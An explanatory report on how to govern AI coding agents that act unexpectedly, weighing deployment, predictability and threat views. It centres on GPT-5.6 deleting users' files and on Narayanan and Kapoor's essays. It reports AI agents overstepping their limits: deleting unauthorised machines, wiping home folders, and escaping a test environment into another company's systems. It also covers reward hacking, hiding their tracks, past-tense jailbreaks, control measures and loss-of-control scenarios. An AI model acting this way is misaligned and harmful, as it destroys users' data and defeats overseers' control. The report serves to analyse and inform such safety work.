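# Human control of deployment and the management of AI systems that behave unexpectedly

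## The dispute and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on a computer, such as editing files, running commands or browsing the web, and chooses its own steps towards a goal that a person has set. Agents sometimes do things that nobody intended, and the people who build, use and study them disagree about what kind of problem this is. Some see it as a problem of human choices about where an agent runs and what permissions it has, some as a problem of agents being unpredictable, and some as a problem of the prospect of systems that pursue their own goals. The question drew wide public attention in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, as NPR reported in *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

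A smaller case from the same month shows the disagreement more clearly. On 9 July OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of models that programmers can run inside Codex, its coding agent. Within days a few users reported that it had unexpectedly deleted their files. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex engineering team, said this happened most often when users had switched on full access and were running Codex without its isolation and review features. The model needed a temporary folder and tried to define one by changing HOME, the setting that tells programs where a user's personal folder is. It then made what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake" and deleted the personal folder.

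On the *deployment view*, harms come mainly from human decisions about use and are best managed through those decisions. The user gave a fallible program authority over every file on the machine and removed the barriers that would have contained an error, so the remedy is narrower permissions, working isolation and back-ups. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that most safety questions cannot be answered until someone specifies the context in which a model will run. They were writing mainly about misuse, and thought the argument held for accidents "though less strongly". Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also covers accidents. It recommends controls including "least privilege", under which an agent gets only the access its task requires, and designs that let people reverse what an agent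 has done.

The *predictability view* accepts that the model had no motive and may be only a tool, but holds that the user who switched on full access had no good way of knowing that ordinary work might delete a home folder. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI says that this should not happen even in unprotected mode. Nobody can choose permissions sensibly for a tool without some idea of how it will behave, so on this view the case calls for technical work on the model, measurement of how often it errs, and oversight wherever it runs. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, shares part of this view. It argues that some interventions belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the context of use, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. Scientific American's opinion piece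 *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* starts from the same unpredictability but concludes that aligning such models with human values is not feasible.

The *threat view* treats capable systems as possible adversaries. Its adherents need not believe that GPT-5.6 meant any harm. They see the deleted folder as a sign of how much damage a system with wide access can do before anyone steps in, and they worry that a later system could do such things on purpose. They therefore want containment that would hold against a system trying to defeat it, and tests that look for hidden aims. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers systems that seek power in ways their makers did not intend. 80,000 Hours says in *'Warning shots' for AI* that loss of control over powerful systems could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. The *International AI Safety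 Report* (2025) defines "loss of control" as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

All of these camps would have told the user to keep the isolation switched on. They part over whether that would have been enough.

### From language model to agent

A *language model* is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to follow instructions. It produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, adding each to the text before predicting the next. On its own, it can only write. It becomes an *AI agent* when somebody gives it a goal and connects it to tools, such as a browser, a file editor or a set of passwords. The agent can then decide on a step, observe the result and use it to decide on the next, as Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human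 hands it'* explains.

The *harness*, the software around the model, turns what the model writes into actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The harness may ask the user to approve the call. It then runs the call and returns the result to the model, which can issue another. A session may go through hundreds of these rounds. An agent on a personal computer typically has the same privileges as the person who started it.

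A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a deployer gives the model before any user speaks to it. A *sandbox* is an isolated computer environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. People choose how much the sandbox restricts the agent. Under one preset in OpenAI's documentation for Codex, the agent can edit files and run commands inside its working folder automatically, but asks before it edits files elsewhere or runs commands that need the network. People who want no changes made can choose a read-only mode.

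The *developer* is the organization that trains a model, and the *deployer* is the organization that puts it to use. Sometimes they are the same, as when OpenAI's staff use OpenAI's models. The *deployment context* is everything people decide about a model's use: the task, the users, the tools and permissions, the instructions, the monitoring, and how serious an error would be.

However carefully people settle these things, the agent still has choices to make. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) contrasts older automated systems, which work within fixed actions and predefined workflows, with agents that must interpret vague requests in ordinary language. The researchers Passi and Singh call the resulting freedom *delegated discretion*. Lawyers face the same difficulty with human agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that people are able to use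 delegated power for more purposes than they are allowed to. This gap is wide in computing, where a single permission to delete files covers both the files an agent should delete and those it should keep.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes an agent that a user had authorised to delete three remote machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent could not find those names where it was looking, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the work running on them and removed files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to eagerness to finish the task and partly to reading instructions too permissively, assuming that "actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited".

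### Why the same model can behave differently

Part of the variation comes from how a model produces text. At each step the model assigns a score *z* to every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities, usually by the formula

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

and then draws one token at random according to them. The number T, called the temperature, sets how adventurous the draw is: near zero the top-scoring token almost always wins, and higher values give the others more of a chance. In a chat, a different draw may mean no more than a different adjective. In an agent it may mean a different command, whose result goes back into the model and alters everything after it. Small chances also add up over a long session. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step carried one chance in a thousand of a destructive slip, independently of the rest. Over 300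 steps the chance of at least one slip would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent.

For this reason, a single successful trial is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI tests its coding models by taking records of real sessions, cutting each off at some point, and having a model generate a new continuation. By running an old and a new model from the same starting points, the company can compare how often each misbehaves, but it can't predict what either will do in a particular session.

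OpenAI observed that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, could be more prone to overstep what users wanted when the system prompt stressed persistence. Instructions can also get lost in a long session, because the harness may compress the earlier part to make room and drop a rule the user set at the start. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone cannot fix this, since the model no longer receives the rule.

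Developers train a model's behaviour rather than write it. When ordinary software deletes the wrong folder, a programmer can look for the faulty line and correct it. A language model's behaviour is spread over an enormous number of numerical values adjusted in training, so there is no line about HOME to correct. Developers can change the behaviour with further training or work around it with instructions, and then have to measure it again. OpenAI has done both. It gave earlier models extra cautionary prompts to stop them overwriting users' work, and trained GPT-5.6 to avoid doing so without those prompts.

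*Reliability* is how consistently and predictably a system behaves across repeated runs and small changes in conditions. It differs from average success because two agents can each complete nine tasks in ten, yet one may fail on the same task every time while the other fails on any task at random.

Training can also teach a model the wrong behaviour. *Reward hacking* means obtaining a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend, for example by altering a test so that faulty code passes it. *Misalignment* is a tendency, acquired in training, to pursue something other than what developers or users intended. It can be anything from a careless habit to a hostile scheme, and OpenAI's severity levels for misaligned behaviour help distinguish the two. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored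 data without approval. Level 4 requires the behaviour to be part of a broader misaligned plan. The substituted machines are a fair example of misalignment in the weaker sense. The deleted home folder may not be misalignment at all, if Sottiaux is right that the model made a mistake in a command.

### Cause, responsibility and the point of intervention

People arguing about agents often conflate what caused a harm, who should answer for it, and where an intervention would work best. The case of the lost files shows why it helps to separate these questions.

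The files would have survived without the faulty command, and they would probably have survived the command if it had run inside a sandbox. Whether people call the command or the lack of a sandbox "the cause" depends on which they regard as normal. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the deletions to the model acting autonomously. The entry's summary is machine-written and does not represent the OECD's official views. Sottiaux's statement cites both the user's settings and the model's mistake. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, the software engineer Bruno Lemos blamed the user's configuration when the first complaint appeared, but later changed his mind and reported that the model had deleted his own production database.

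Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of agents damaging or leaking files and sorted the causes under model, harness and user. A report can fall under more than one heading, but the sorting still takes judgement. For example, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. Zhong and colleagues cite this as a failing of the harness, because its rigid rules gave people a reason to switch protection off, although one might expect to find it under "user".

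People have to answer for a model's faulty step because the model cannot pay compensation or lose a licence. K. Ramarao Kanneganti, chief technology officer of the company Aganitha AI, told The New Indian Express that people can delegate work to AI but cannot delegate away responsibility. That leaves open which people are responsible. *AI as Normal Technology* assigns primary responsibility for mitigating accidents to developers and deployers together, and in the case of the lost files the deployer was often the person who suffered the loss. One can argue that someone who removes the safeguards accepts the risk, or that OpenAI owes its users something regardless of their settings, because it offered the mode and said that such deletions should not occur in it.

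The best place to intervene may be a part of the system that did not cause the harm. Ordinary file systems did not cause anyone to lose their home folder, but changing them might prevent more losses than retraining the model or lecturing its users. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, so the user can reject a mistaken deletion before it takes effect. OpenAI chose to act in several places. The Decoder reports that it was revising its documentation, steering people towards safer permission modes and adding safeguards. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) names the two ends of this range. "Downstream" safety assesses a system in its context of use, as engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speeds and weather, while "upstream" safety concerns what a model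 can do beyond any specific application.

A model's error may therefore call for a remedy other than retraining, and the user is not necessarily to blame just because a stricter setting would have prevented the harm.

### What counts as deployment

The word "deployment" has a narrow and a wide sense, and much of the dispute depends on which one is meant. In the narrow sense, a company deploys a model by releasing it to customers. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* uses the word in roughly this way when it separates deployment from training, development and testing. It uses a separate term, "unintentional deployment", for a system that breaks out of its training environment and gains influence in the world although nobody chose to release it. In the wide sense, people deploy a model whenever they give it something to do in some setting, including a test inside the laboratory. OpenAI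 calls use by its own staff "internal deployment", and cautions that results from inside the company do not directly measure safety outside it.

The rest of this report uses the wide sense. Under the narrow sense, the deployment view would not cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory test, and critics could refute the view by pointing to any such escape. That would be too easy, because people also decide how a test's sandbox works, which safeguards to relax and who monitors the test. But under the wide sense, a defender of the view could trace any harm to a human decision and never be proved wrong, because every agent runs in a setting that somebody chose. To be worth testing, the view must also claim that the people who chose the setting could have foreseen the trouble with what they knew, and that a different choice open to them would have prevented it.

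Several kinds of evidence bear on that claim and its rivals. Records of past incidents show what sorts of failure people notice and how they explain them, but not how often agents fail. Investigations of the agent incidents of 2026 can trace one chain of events in enough detail to identify the missing safeguard, but each concerns a case that drew attention because it was bad. Controlled experiments can vary either the model or the setting while keeping the other fixed, which separates influences that occur together in real accidents. Measurements over repeated runs can show how well past behaviour predicts the next run. Studies of human oversight test whether the people who approve or watch an agent's actions catch errors in time. The law shows who has to answer for a harm, but is only indirect evidence of what caused it.

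## The argument for controlling where models are used

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, have made the fullest case for the deployment view in a series of essays since 2024. Their argument starts with what information a model has about how people use its output, then turns to how people hand power to machines, how quickly they do so and what controls they have. Some of these claims have held up better than others since the agent incidents of 2026.

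### Harm depends on facts outside the model

The main example in the 2024 AI Snake Oil essay is phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into opening a malicious page or file. An attacker trying to break into a company might read its employees' social media profiles, choose targets, write each of them a personal message and then use the passwords he collects. He uses the model only to write the message, which might tell an employee that a project has an urgent deadline and that she needs to click on a link. A manager could send the same email for honest reasons, and the model has no access to the linked page that makes the attacker's version malicious.

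A model that sees only the request must treat a phisher and a manager alike when they ask for the same email. If it complies, the phisher gets his email, and if it refuses, honest users lose help with ordinary correspondence. Better training cannot remove the problem, because the model would still lack the information to tell them apart. If, hypothetically, one such request in a thousand came from a phisher, a model that refused them all would turn away 999 honest users for every phisher, and the phisher could still write the email himself.

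In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving a model enough context to judge a user's intentions would require extensive access to that user's personal information. Such access would violate the principle of least privilege and give attackers a new way to steal data. It would also not help much against a determined attacker, who chooses what to show the model.

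They find the same difficulty with bioterrorism and propaganda. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions to a model would be about general synthetic biology, so a model guaranteed never to help him would have to refuse bioengineers too. A propagandist can mislead people without false statements by having a model summarise real news stories accurately and adding the misleading context himself.

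Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented. They still think it reasonable for developers to make models refuse all nudity, because society loses much less from that than from a refusal to write emails. A blanket refusal can therefore make sense even when the model lacks the information to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, provided little is lost by refusing both.

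They want the main defences against most misuse placed where attacks arrive, in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also favour monitoring by whoever hosts a model, because an analyst reviewing an account can examine hundreds of queries together, and sometimes the finished attack as well. They think *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a model do harm, should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead it, because a developer has a reason not to look for misuse it cannot prevent: finding any would mean admitting that it had released a dangerous product.

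This argument is strong for misuse but applies only partly to accidents, because the phisher hides the decisive fact from the model, while the user who lost his home folder to GPT-5.6 hid nothing. He would have wanted the folder deleted in hardly any context. Narayanan and Kapoor need further premises to show that people should manage accidents mainly through deployment, and the 2025 essay supplies them.

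### Power, permission and the speed of adoption

The first of these distinguishes a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. People who fear a loss of control expect rising capability to give AI systems more and more power, until nobody can restrain them. Those who expect *superintelligence*, AI far beyond human ability, tend to doubt that anyone could keep such a system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which aims to ensure that a powerful system would not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they concentrate on keeping capability from turning into power, while people can still decide how much power a system gets.

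In Codex, for example, GPT-5.6 has the same capability in read-only mode as it has with full access to a machine, but far less power. The distinction between capability and power is useful for safety only as long as the permissions hold. A system that could get around a restriction on its own could use its capability to gain power that nobody had decided to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders will have capable AI too, and can examine the internals of the system they are trying to restrain. They also doubt that AI will become meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their essay, disputes their dismissal of superintelligence.

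People could also keep control of the decision and make it badly. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions slow people down where errors would have serious consequences. In earlier work they compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They say a major reason is safety, because it is hard to anticipate during testing all the conditions a complex model will meet.

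One example is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and flooded doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it used information that would arrive too late to be useful in practice.

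Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to require AI systems to perform reliably on minor tasks before trusting them with consequential ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone let such a system make consequential decisions. The sepsis tool suggests this is optimistic, because hospitals were using it before its fault was discovered, even though they were generally slow to adopt complex models.

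AI Futures Project puts slow adoption first on its list of disputed theses. A Financial Times column by John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor, cited in Nageswaran's *Do humans know when to stop?*, adds a reason to doubt that slow adoption protects anyone. AI must be reliable nearly all the time across many kinds of task to replace workers, but it may need to succeed at hacking only about half the time to be dangerous on a large scale. If so, the unreliability that keeps a hospital from buying a system would do little to deter a criminal from using it.

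Narayanan has continued to defend the premise as a claim about the economy. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview with Persuasion, he said that so many things have to go right between a new capability and its effects that the effects will take decades. But he and Kapoor wrote in May 2026 that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. The same seems true of some accidents. The programmers who lost files in July had given GPT-5.6 full access within days of its release, and no institution made them start small.

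### Controls and the system around the model

Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of control focus too much on two extremes. One is to align the model and leave safety decisions to it while it runs. The other is to have a person approve every action, which gives up most of the benefit of automation. They argue that the person will either end up approving actions without properly reviewing them, or the system will lose out to a less safe competitor.

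Engineers in other fields already use methods that fall between these extremes. For example, a shop might let an agent answer customers and issue refunds. Under *least privilege*, the agent can read orders but not the payroll. *Audits* before and after launch test it on old complaints to see how often it pays the wrong amount. *Monitoring* alerts staff when the pattern of refunds looks odd. A *circuit breaker* stops all payments once the hourly total passes a set limit. A *fail-safe* puts the system into a safe state when something goes wrong, so it pays no refunds if the agent cannot reach the order records. *Formal verification* proves mathematically that code meets its specification. The shop could use it to show that its payment program never refunds more than the customer paid, whatever the agent requests.

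That last guarantee holds even if nobody can predict what the agent will do, which is a large part of the appeal of such controls. But they only protect against dangers that somebody has thought of in advance. The proof would not stop the agent from giving customers false advice about their legal rights, for example, because doing so transfers no money.

Other controls on Narayanan and Kapoor's list come from technical AI safety research. They include language models that judge whether a proposed action is safe, systems that learn when to refer a decision to a person, and simpler, more reliable AI that oversees more capable AI. So their position allows for plenty of technical work, although most of what they recommend concerns the system around the model.

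Fail-safes and circuit breakers belong to *system safety*, a branch of engineering that Nancy Leveson of MIT has done much to shape. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argued that accidents in complex systems often happen even though every component works as specified. The components interact in ways nobody planned for, and the controls that should keep the system within safe limits are missing or inadequate. She therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators. An investigator who follows her approach asks why the controls were inadequate, rather than stopping at the broken part or the last person who touched it.

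Adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves to the machinery they run, provide an example from outside AI. Such a controller uses the machinery's signals to estimate its properties. During smooth running the signals contain little information, so the estimates can drift until the machinery begins to oscillate. The oscillation provides new information, the estimates improve and the machinery settles down again. This behaviour, known as bursting, is incomprehensible to an operator who has not met it before. It appears only when the controller is running real machinery, so engineers cannot find it by testing the controller alone.

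System safety gives good support to the claim that nobody can certify a model as safe for every use. Engineers still have to consider the model, because its behaviour, like that of any other component, affects what the rest of the system has to withstand. Bursting also shows that it is hard to decide where to put a component when it will behave differently there than on the test bench, which is a problem for the deployment view as well.

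### Resilience or restriction

Because controls sometimes fail, Narayanan and Kapoor centre their policy on *resilience*. They take the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who define it as a system's capacity to deal with harm. Marchant and Stevens distinguish resilience from liability, which also deals with harm after it happens, and from risk analysis and precaution, which try to deal with it beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor think risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly because its risks are so hard to establish before people use it. Much of what they recommend still has to happen in advance, such as strengthening defences and setting up early warning systems, to limit the harm when it comes.

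The rival policy to resilience is *nonproliferation*, which keeps powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on publishing models. It gives control to governments and developers, whereas resilience usually leaves it with deployers and users. Narayanan and Kapoor object that central control creates single points of failure, because an attacker can exploit a flaw in one model in all the products that depend on it. They admit that some of their own proposals, including the open release of models, would make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared.

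The journalist Derek Thompson disputed this part of their argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, he agreed that AI would change the labour market slowly, but thought its dangers emerge in ways even its developers do not foresee, so governments must stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly, and were enforceable only because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most.

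Narayanan and Kapoor offer the early internet as a better precedent. Computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading e-commerce sites. Defenders responded with safer browsers and operating systems, faster fixes and payments to people who reported flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers. They concede that the transition was painful, and that repeating it would put schools, hospitals and power grids at risk.

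They also concede that governments have done little to build resilience, because it requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, which the US federal government is not known for doing well. This weakens their case more than they acknowledge. They recommend resilience partly because restriction would be so hard to enforce, but by their own description resilience requires a competence that the federal government has yet to show.

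### "Rogue" machines and negligent people

A related group of critics focuses less on where controls belong than on who gets the blame. In 2023 leading AI executives signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Narayanan replied on the website of fast.ai, a teaching and research group Howard co-founded. They argued that history gives more reason to fear the people who control a technology than the technology itself, and that rules against imagined rogue systems might entrench the companies asking for them.

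*The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, is harsher. It argues that promises of machines that think and warnings of machines that kill are two forms of the same hype, which distracts the public from what companies are doing to workers and to people subject to automated decisions. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, made a similar complaint in 2023 from the standpoint of safety engineering. It said that the British government's AI summit that year, which emphasised the most advanced models, looked increasingly like "safety washing".

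Commentators made these arguments again after the incidents of 2026. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines but is likely to obscure the real issues. In *AI Isn't That Dangerous* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges writes that there is no rogue AI, only AI that somebody forgot to turn off or was not watching. Gyges proposes making companies pay attention, as the law already does with airlines and pharmacists.

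In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) give a philosophical version of this argument. They find a contradiction in the idea of a system intelligent enough to cope with any situation but so literal-minded that it follows one command to disaster. They argue that a truly general intelligence would notice that its plan had stopped making sense and reconsider it. Language models cannot do this; they continue whatever course of action the preceding text started, and so cannot take responsibility for it.

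If Archer and Suhendra are right, people must answer for what agents do, which few participants in the dispute deny. But the systems they describe can act skilfully in many settings and cannot tell when their course of action has become absurd, so they would be hard to deploy safely even if they had no motives. Objecting to the word "rogue" is also not enough to support the charge of negligence. That requires showing, case by case, that a careful person in the same position would have acted differently.

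Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects the whole approach. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, he predicts that some agents will act with no one able to control them or answer for them. Gyges says that people can unplug today's AI because it constantly needs their electricity, hardware and maintenance. Joseph answers this kind of claim by pointing out that someone must trace the harm to a particular agent, find the machines it runs on and have the means to force them off. Gyges is right about a model in its developer's own data centre, provided someone is watching, but Joseph's conditions become hard to meet when copies run on unknown machines in several countries.

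### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed in 2026

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They have also studied how consistently agents behave, and *At a glance*, their newsletter's index, lists a February 2026 paper on agent reliability among their work. They revised their view more substantially in September 2026 in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay responding to that summer's events at OpenAI and Anthropic.

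By then, many AI safety researchers had attributed those events to a failure of alignment that would get worse as agents learned to reason covertly, while many security specialists had blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor side mostly with the security specialists, and say that known methods of control would have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face. But they don't think the methods of the past 30 years are enough. They write that controlling more capable agents will take new research, tools that put existing research to use, and changes inside companies to make sure people use those tools. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

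They also list what they got wrong. They paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, and they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly capability could rise in particular fields such as cybersecurity, because they played down how uneven AI progress is.

The second admission matters most for the argument. It is consistent with the premise that people decide how much power a system gets, but it removes much of the reason to expect them to decide well without outside pressure. The account of slow and careful adoption was meant to provide that reason.

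Narayanan and Kapoor think the incidents also support their expectation that trouble will become visible while it is still small. They note that the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is also to be expected of the cases that came to light, because an agent that covered its tracks well would be missing from the evidence.

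### Competition between deployers

If people decide how much power a system gets, competition may push them to grant too much. A company that restricts its agents tightly can lose customers to one that doesn't. Joseph thinks competitive pressure encourages rapid development at the expense of safety and control. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a less safe product can drive out one that needs a person's approval at every step.

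Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such races are old and that regulators know how to end them. American garment makers, meatpackers and steamboat operators cut corners on safety while other people suffered the consequences. Once regulation makes companies bear the consequences themselves, the race stops. Their modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry, whereas Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. They believe that safety partly explains the difference. They expect less of a race between countries, because an accident mainly harms the country that allowed it, and they point out that nuclear weapons produced an arms race but nuclear power did not. Their analysis excludes military AI.

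Social media is the best counterexample. Companies competed to make their feeds more dependent on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. A car crash is visible, and a regulator can respond by taking away a licence. Some failures by agents, such as deleting a database, are similarly visible. But if an agent gives thousands of people slightly worse advice, the harm is hard to trace, as it is with social media.

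The reply also applies better to deployment to customers than to work inside a laboratory. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor worried more about races to deploy applications than about races to develop AI methods. But the failures they acknowledged in 2026 happened during development and testing, where companies have no customers to lose. They now propose standards for how AI companies govern themselves, to end the companies' habit of moving fast and breaking things. They consider it an open question whether the public reaction to the incidents will change how companies behave.

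### Models without a single deployer

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the numerical values that make it work, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter a copy. This leaves no single deployer to hold to a standard such as least privilege, and a criminal who runs his own copy will not follow that standard voluntarily.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their main defences do not depend on who runs the model. An email filter works the same way whether a phishing message came from a commercial service, an open-weight model or a person. They therefore want policymakers to look at marginal risk, the danger an open release adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. With a larger group of researchers, they judged that risk to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for intimate images made without consent. They accept that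 closed models have an advantage, since the company that hosts one can monitor its users.

They have since become less confident about hacking. In 2025 they wrote that advances in automated flaw-finding tend to favour defenders. By September 2026 they thought it plausible that more capable agents would upset the balance between attack and defence. They considered the evidence uncertain but thought it called for urgent action. They still doubt that restricting open models can do more than buy time.

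An honest user who runs an open-weight agent at home may have no company steering him towards safe settings, and the safeguards that come with his copy are those trained into the model. A criminal can try to remove them, but an ordinary user has no reason to. Open release therefore weakens the case for relying on training to prevent misuse and strengthens the case for using it to prevent accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to agree about accidents. *AI as Normal Technology* cites an essay they wrote with Lazar called *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*.

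### Whether safety also depends on the model

The phishing example shows that the expected harm from using the same model can vary with the context. This does not establish the slogan that safety is not a model property, because expected harm could still vary between models used in the same context. A car's stopping distance, for example, depends on both the road and the tyres.

The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* relies on this point when it argues that each intervention should go wherever it works best. Aviation already works that way, as regulators require trained pilots but still inspect the aircraft. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft before it flies, while other rules cover who may fly it, how to maintain it and where it can land.

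Narayanan and Kapoor's position has always been more moderate than their title suggests. Their 2024 essay allows exceptions and says that aligning models is not useless. It also grants that studying models makes sense when the worry is that people will rely on wrong answers, for instance about an election. In 2025 they credited alignment with reducing harmful and biased outputs. In September 2026 they made the narrower and more defensible claim that extra effort will probably prevent more incidents if it goes into control rather than alignment. In terms of the formula, they accept that H depends on m but think effort is currently better directed at changing c.

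That is a claim about costs and effects, so an argument about the nature of context can't settle it. It could be true for agents that delete files but false for later agents that can work around the controls. AI Futures Project denies that control without alignment is enough to deal with the risk, and the critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls for urgent technical progress on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability if companies and governments invest in it.

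## The argument that unpredictable tools need technical work too

Anyone who follows Narayanan and Kapoor's advice has to decide which permissions an agent can safely have, and that depends on what the agent is likely to do with them. The predictability view is based on this point. Its defenders can accept most of the case for controlling deployment, including the claim that no model is safe in every context.

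### Why a safe context requires a forecast

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper by researchers in Valencia, Cambridge and elsewhere, illustrates the point with six imaginary self-driving cars. All six perform equally well on average, at 62.5 per cent, but they go wrong in different conditions. One car's performance depends on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so their owners can plan journeys accordingly. Two others fail in ways so complicated that there may be no pattern. Their owners are just as free to choose the road, but have little to base the choice on.

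A deployer could write her choice as a rule. She gives the agent a task x in a context c only if

P(harm | x, c) ≤ t

where t is the highest risk she will accept. Someone has to estimate the left-hand side before the agent runs, and that estimate is the forecast. This step in the argument is conceptual, because it follows from what it means to choose a safe context. It has one exception. Some barriers rule out a harm whatever the agent does, as a read-only mode rules out deleted files, and then nobody needs to forecast that harm. But an agent that cannot change anything is of limited use, and somebody still has to know that the barrier will hold.

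A team can do this technical work without retraining the model. For example, a team that uses a language model to clean data could build a second program that predicts when the model's output will be correct, and handle the other cases another way. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that predictability should take priority over performance, so a deployer might reasonably prefer a weaker system whose failures she can anticipate.

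Forecasting is harder for a general-purpose model because nobody can list all the contexts it will be used in. Engineers building a lift can write down what it must do and test it against that description. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) covers both tasks, which it calls specification and verification. But one language model may draft letters, answer medical questions and run commands on a server, so there is no single specification to verify it against.

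The lack of a closed list is a matter of definition, but how much it matters depends on an empirical question: how well behaviour in tests carries over to contexts that nobody tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, give reasons to doubt that it carries over well. In one study they cite, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models. Other researchers got past safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

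A defender of the deployment view can reply that a deployer needs to know about only her own context. A hospital that wants a model to summarise referral letters, for example, can first test it on thousands of old letters. This reply works well for narrow uses but less well for agents, because an agent with discretion changes its own context as it acts. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, point out that an agent can depart from the user's wishes when it turns the goal into a plan, carries out the plan or revises it after an error.

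*Governing AI Agents* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform. The agent might open accounts, install software and write notes that it later rereads. After a few hundred steps, it could be working in a setting that nobody chose as a whole. Any agent with discretion could stray in this way, but people have to measure how far a particular agent does. *Babysitting AI Agents* therefore asks whether agents use their authority as people expect, whereas earlier research asked how much authority people hand over.

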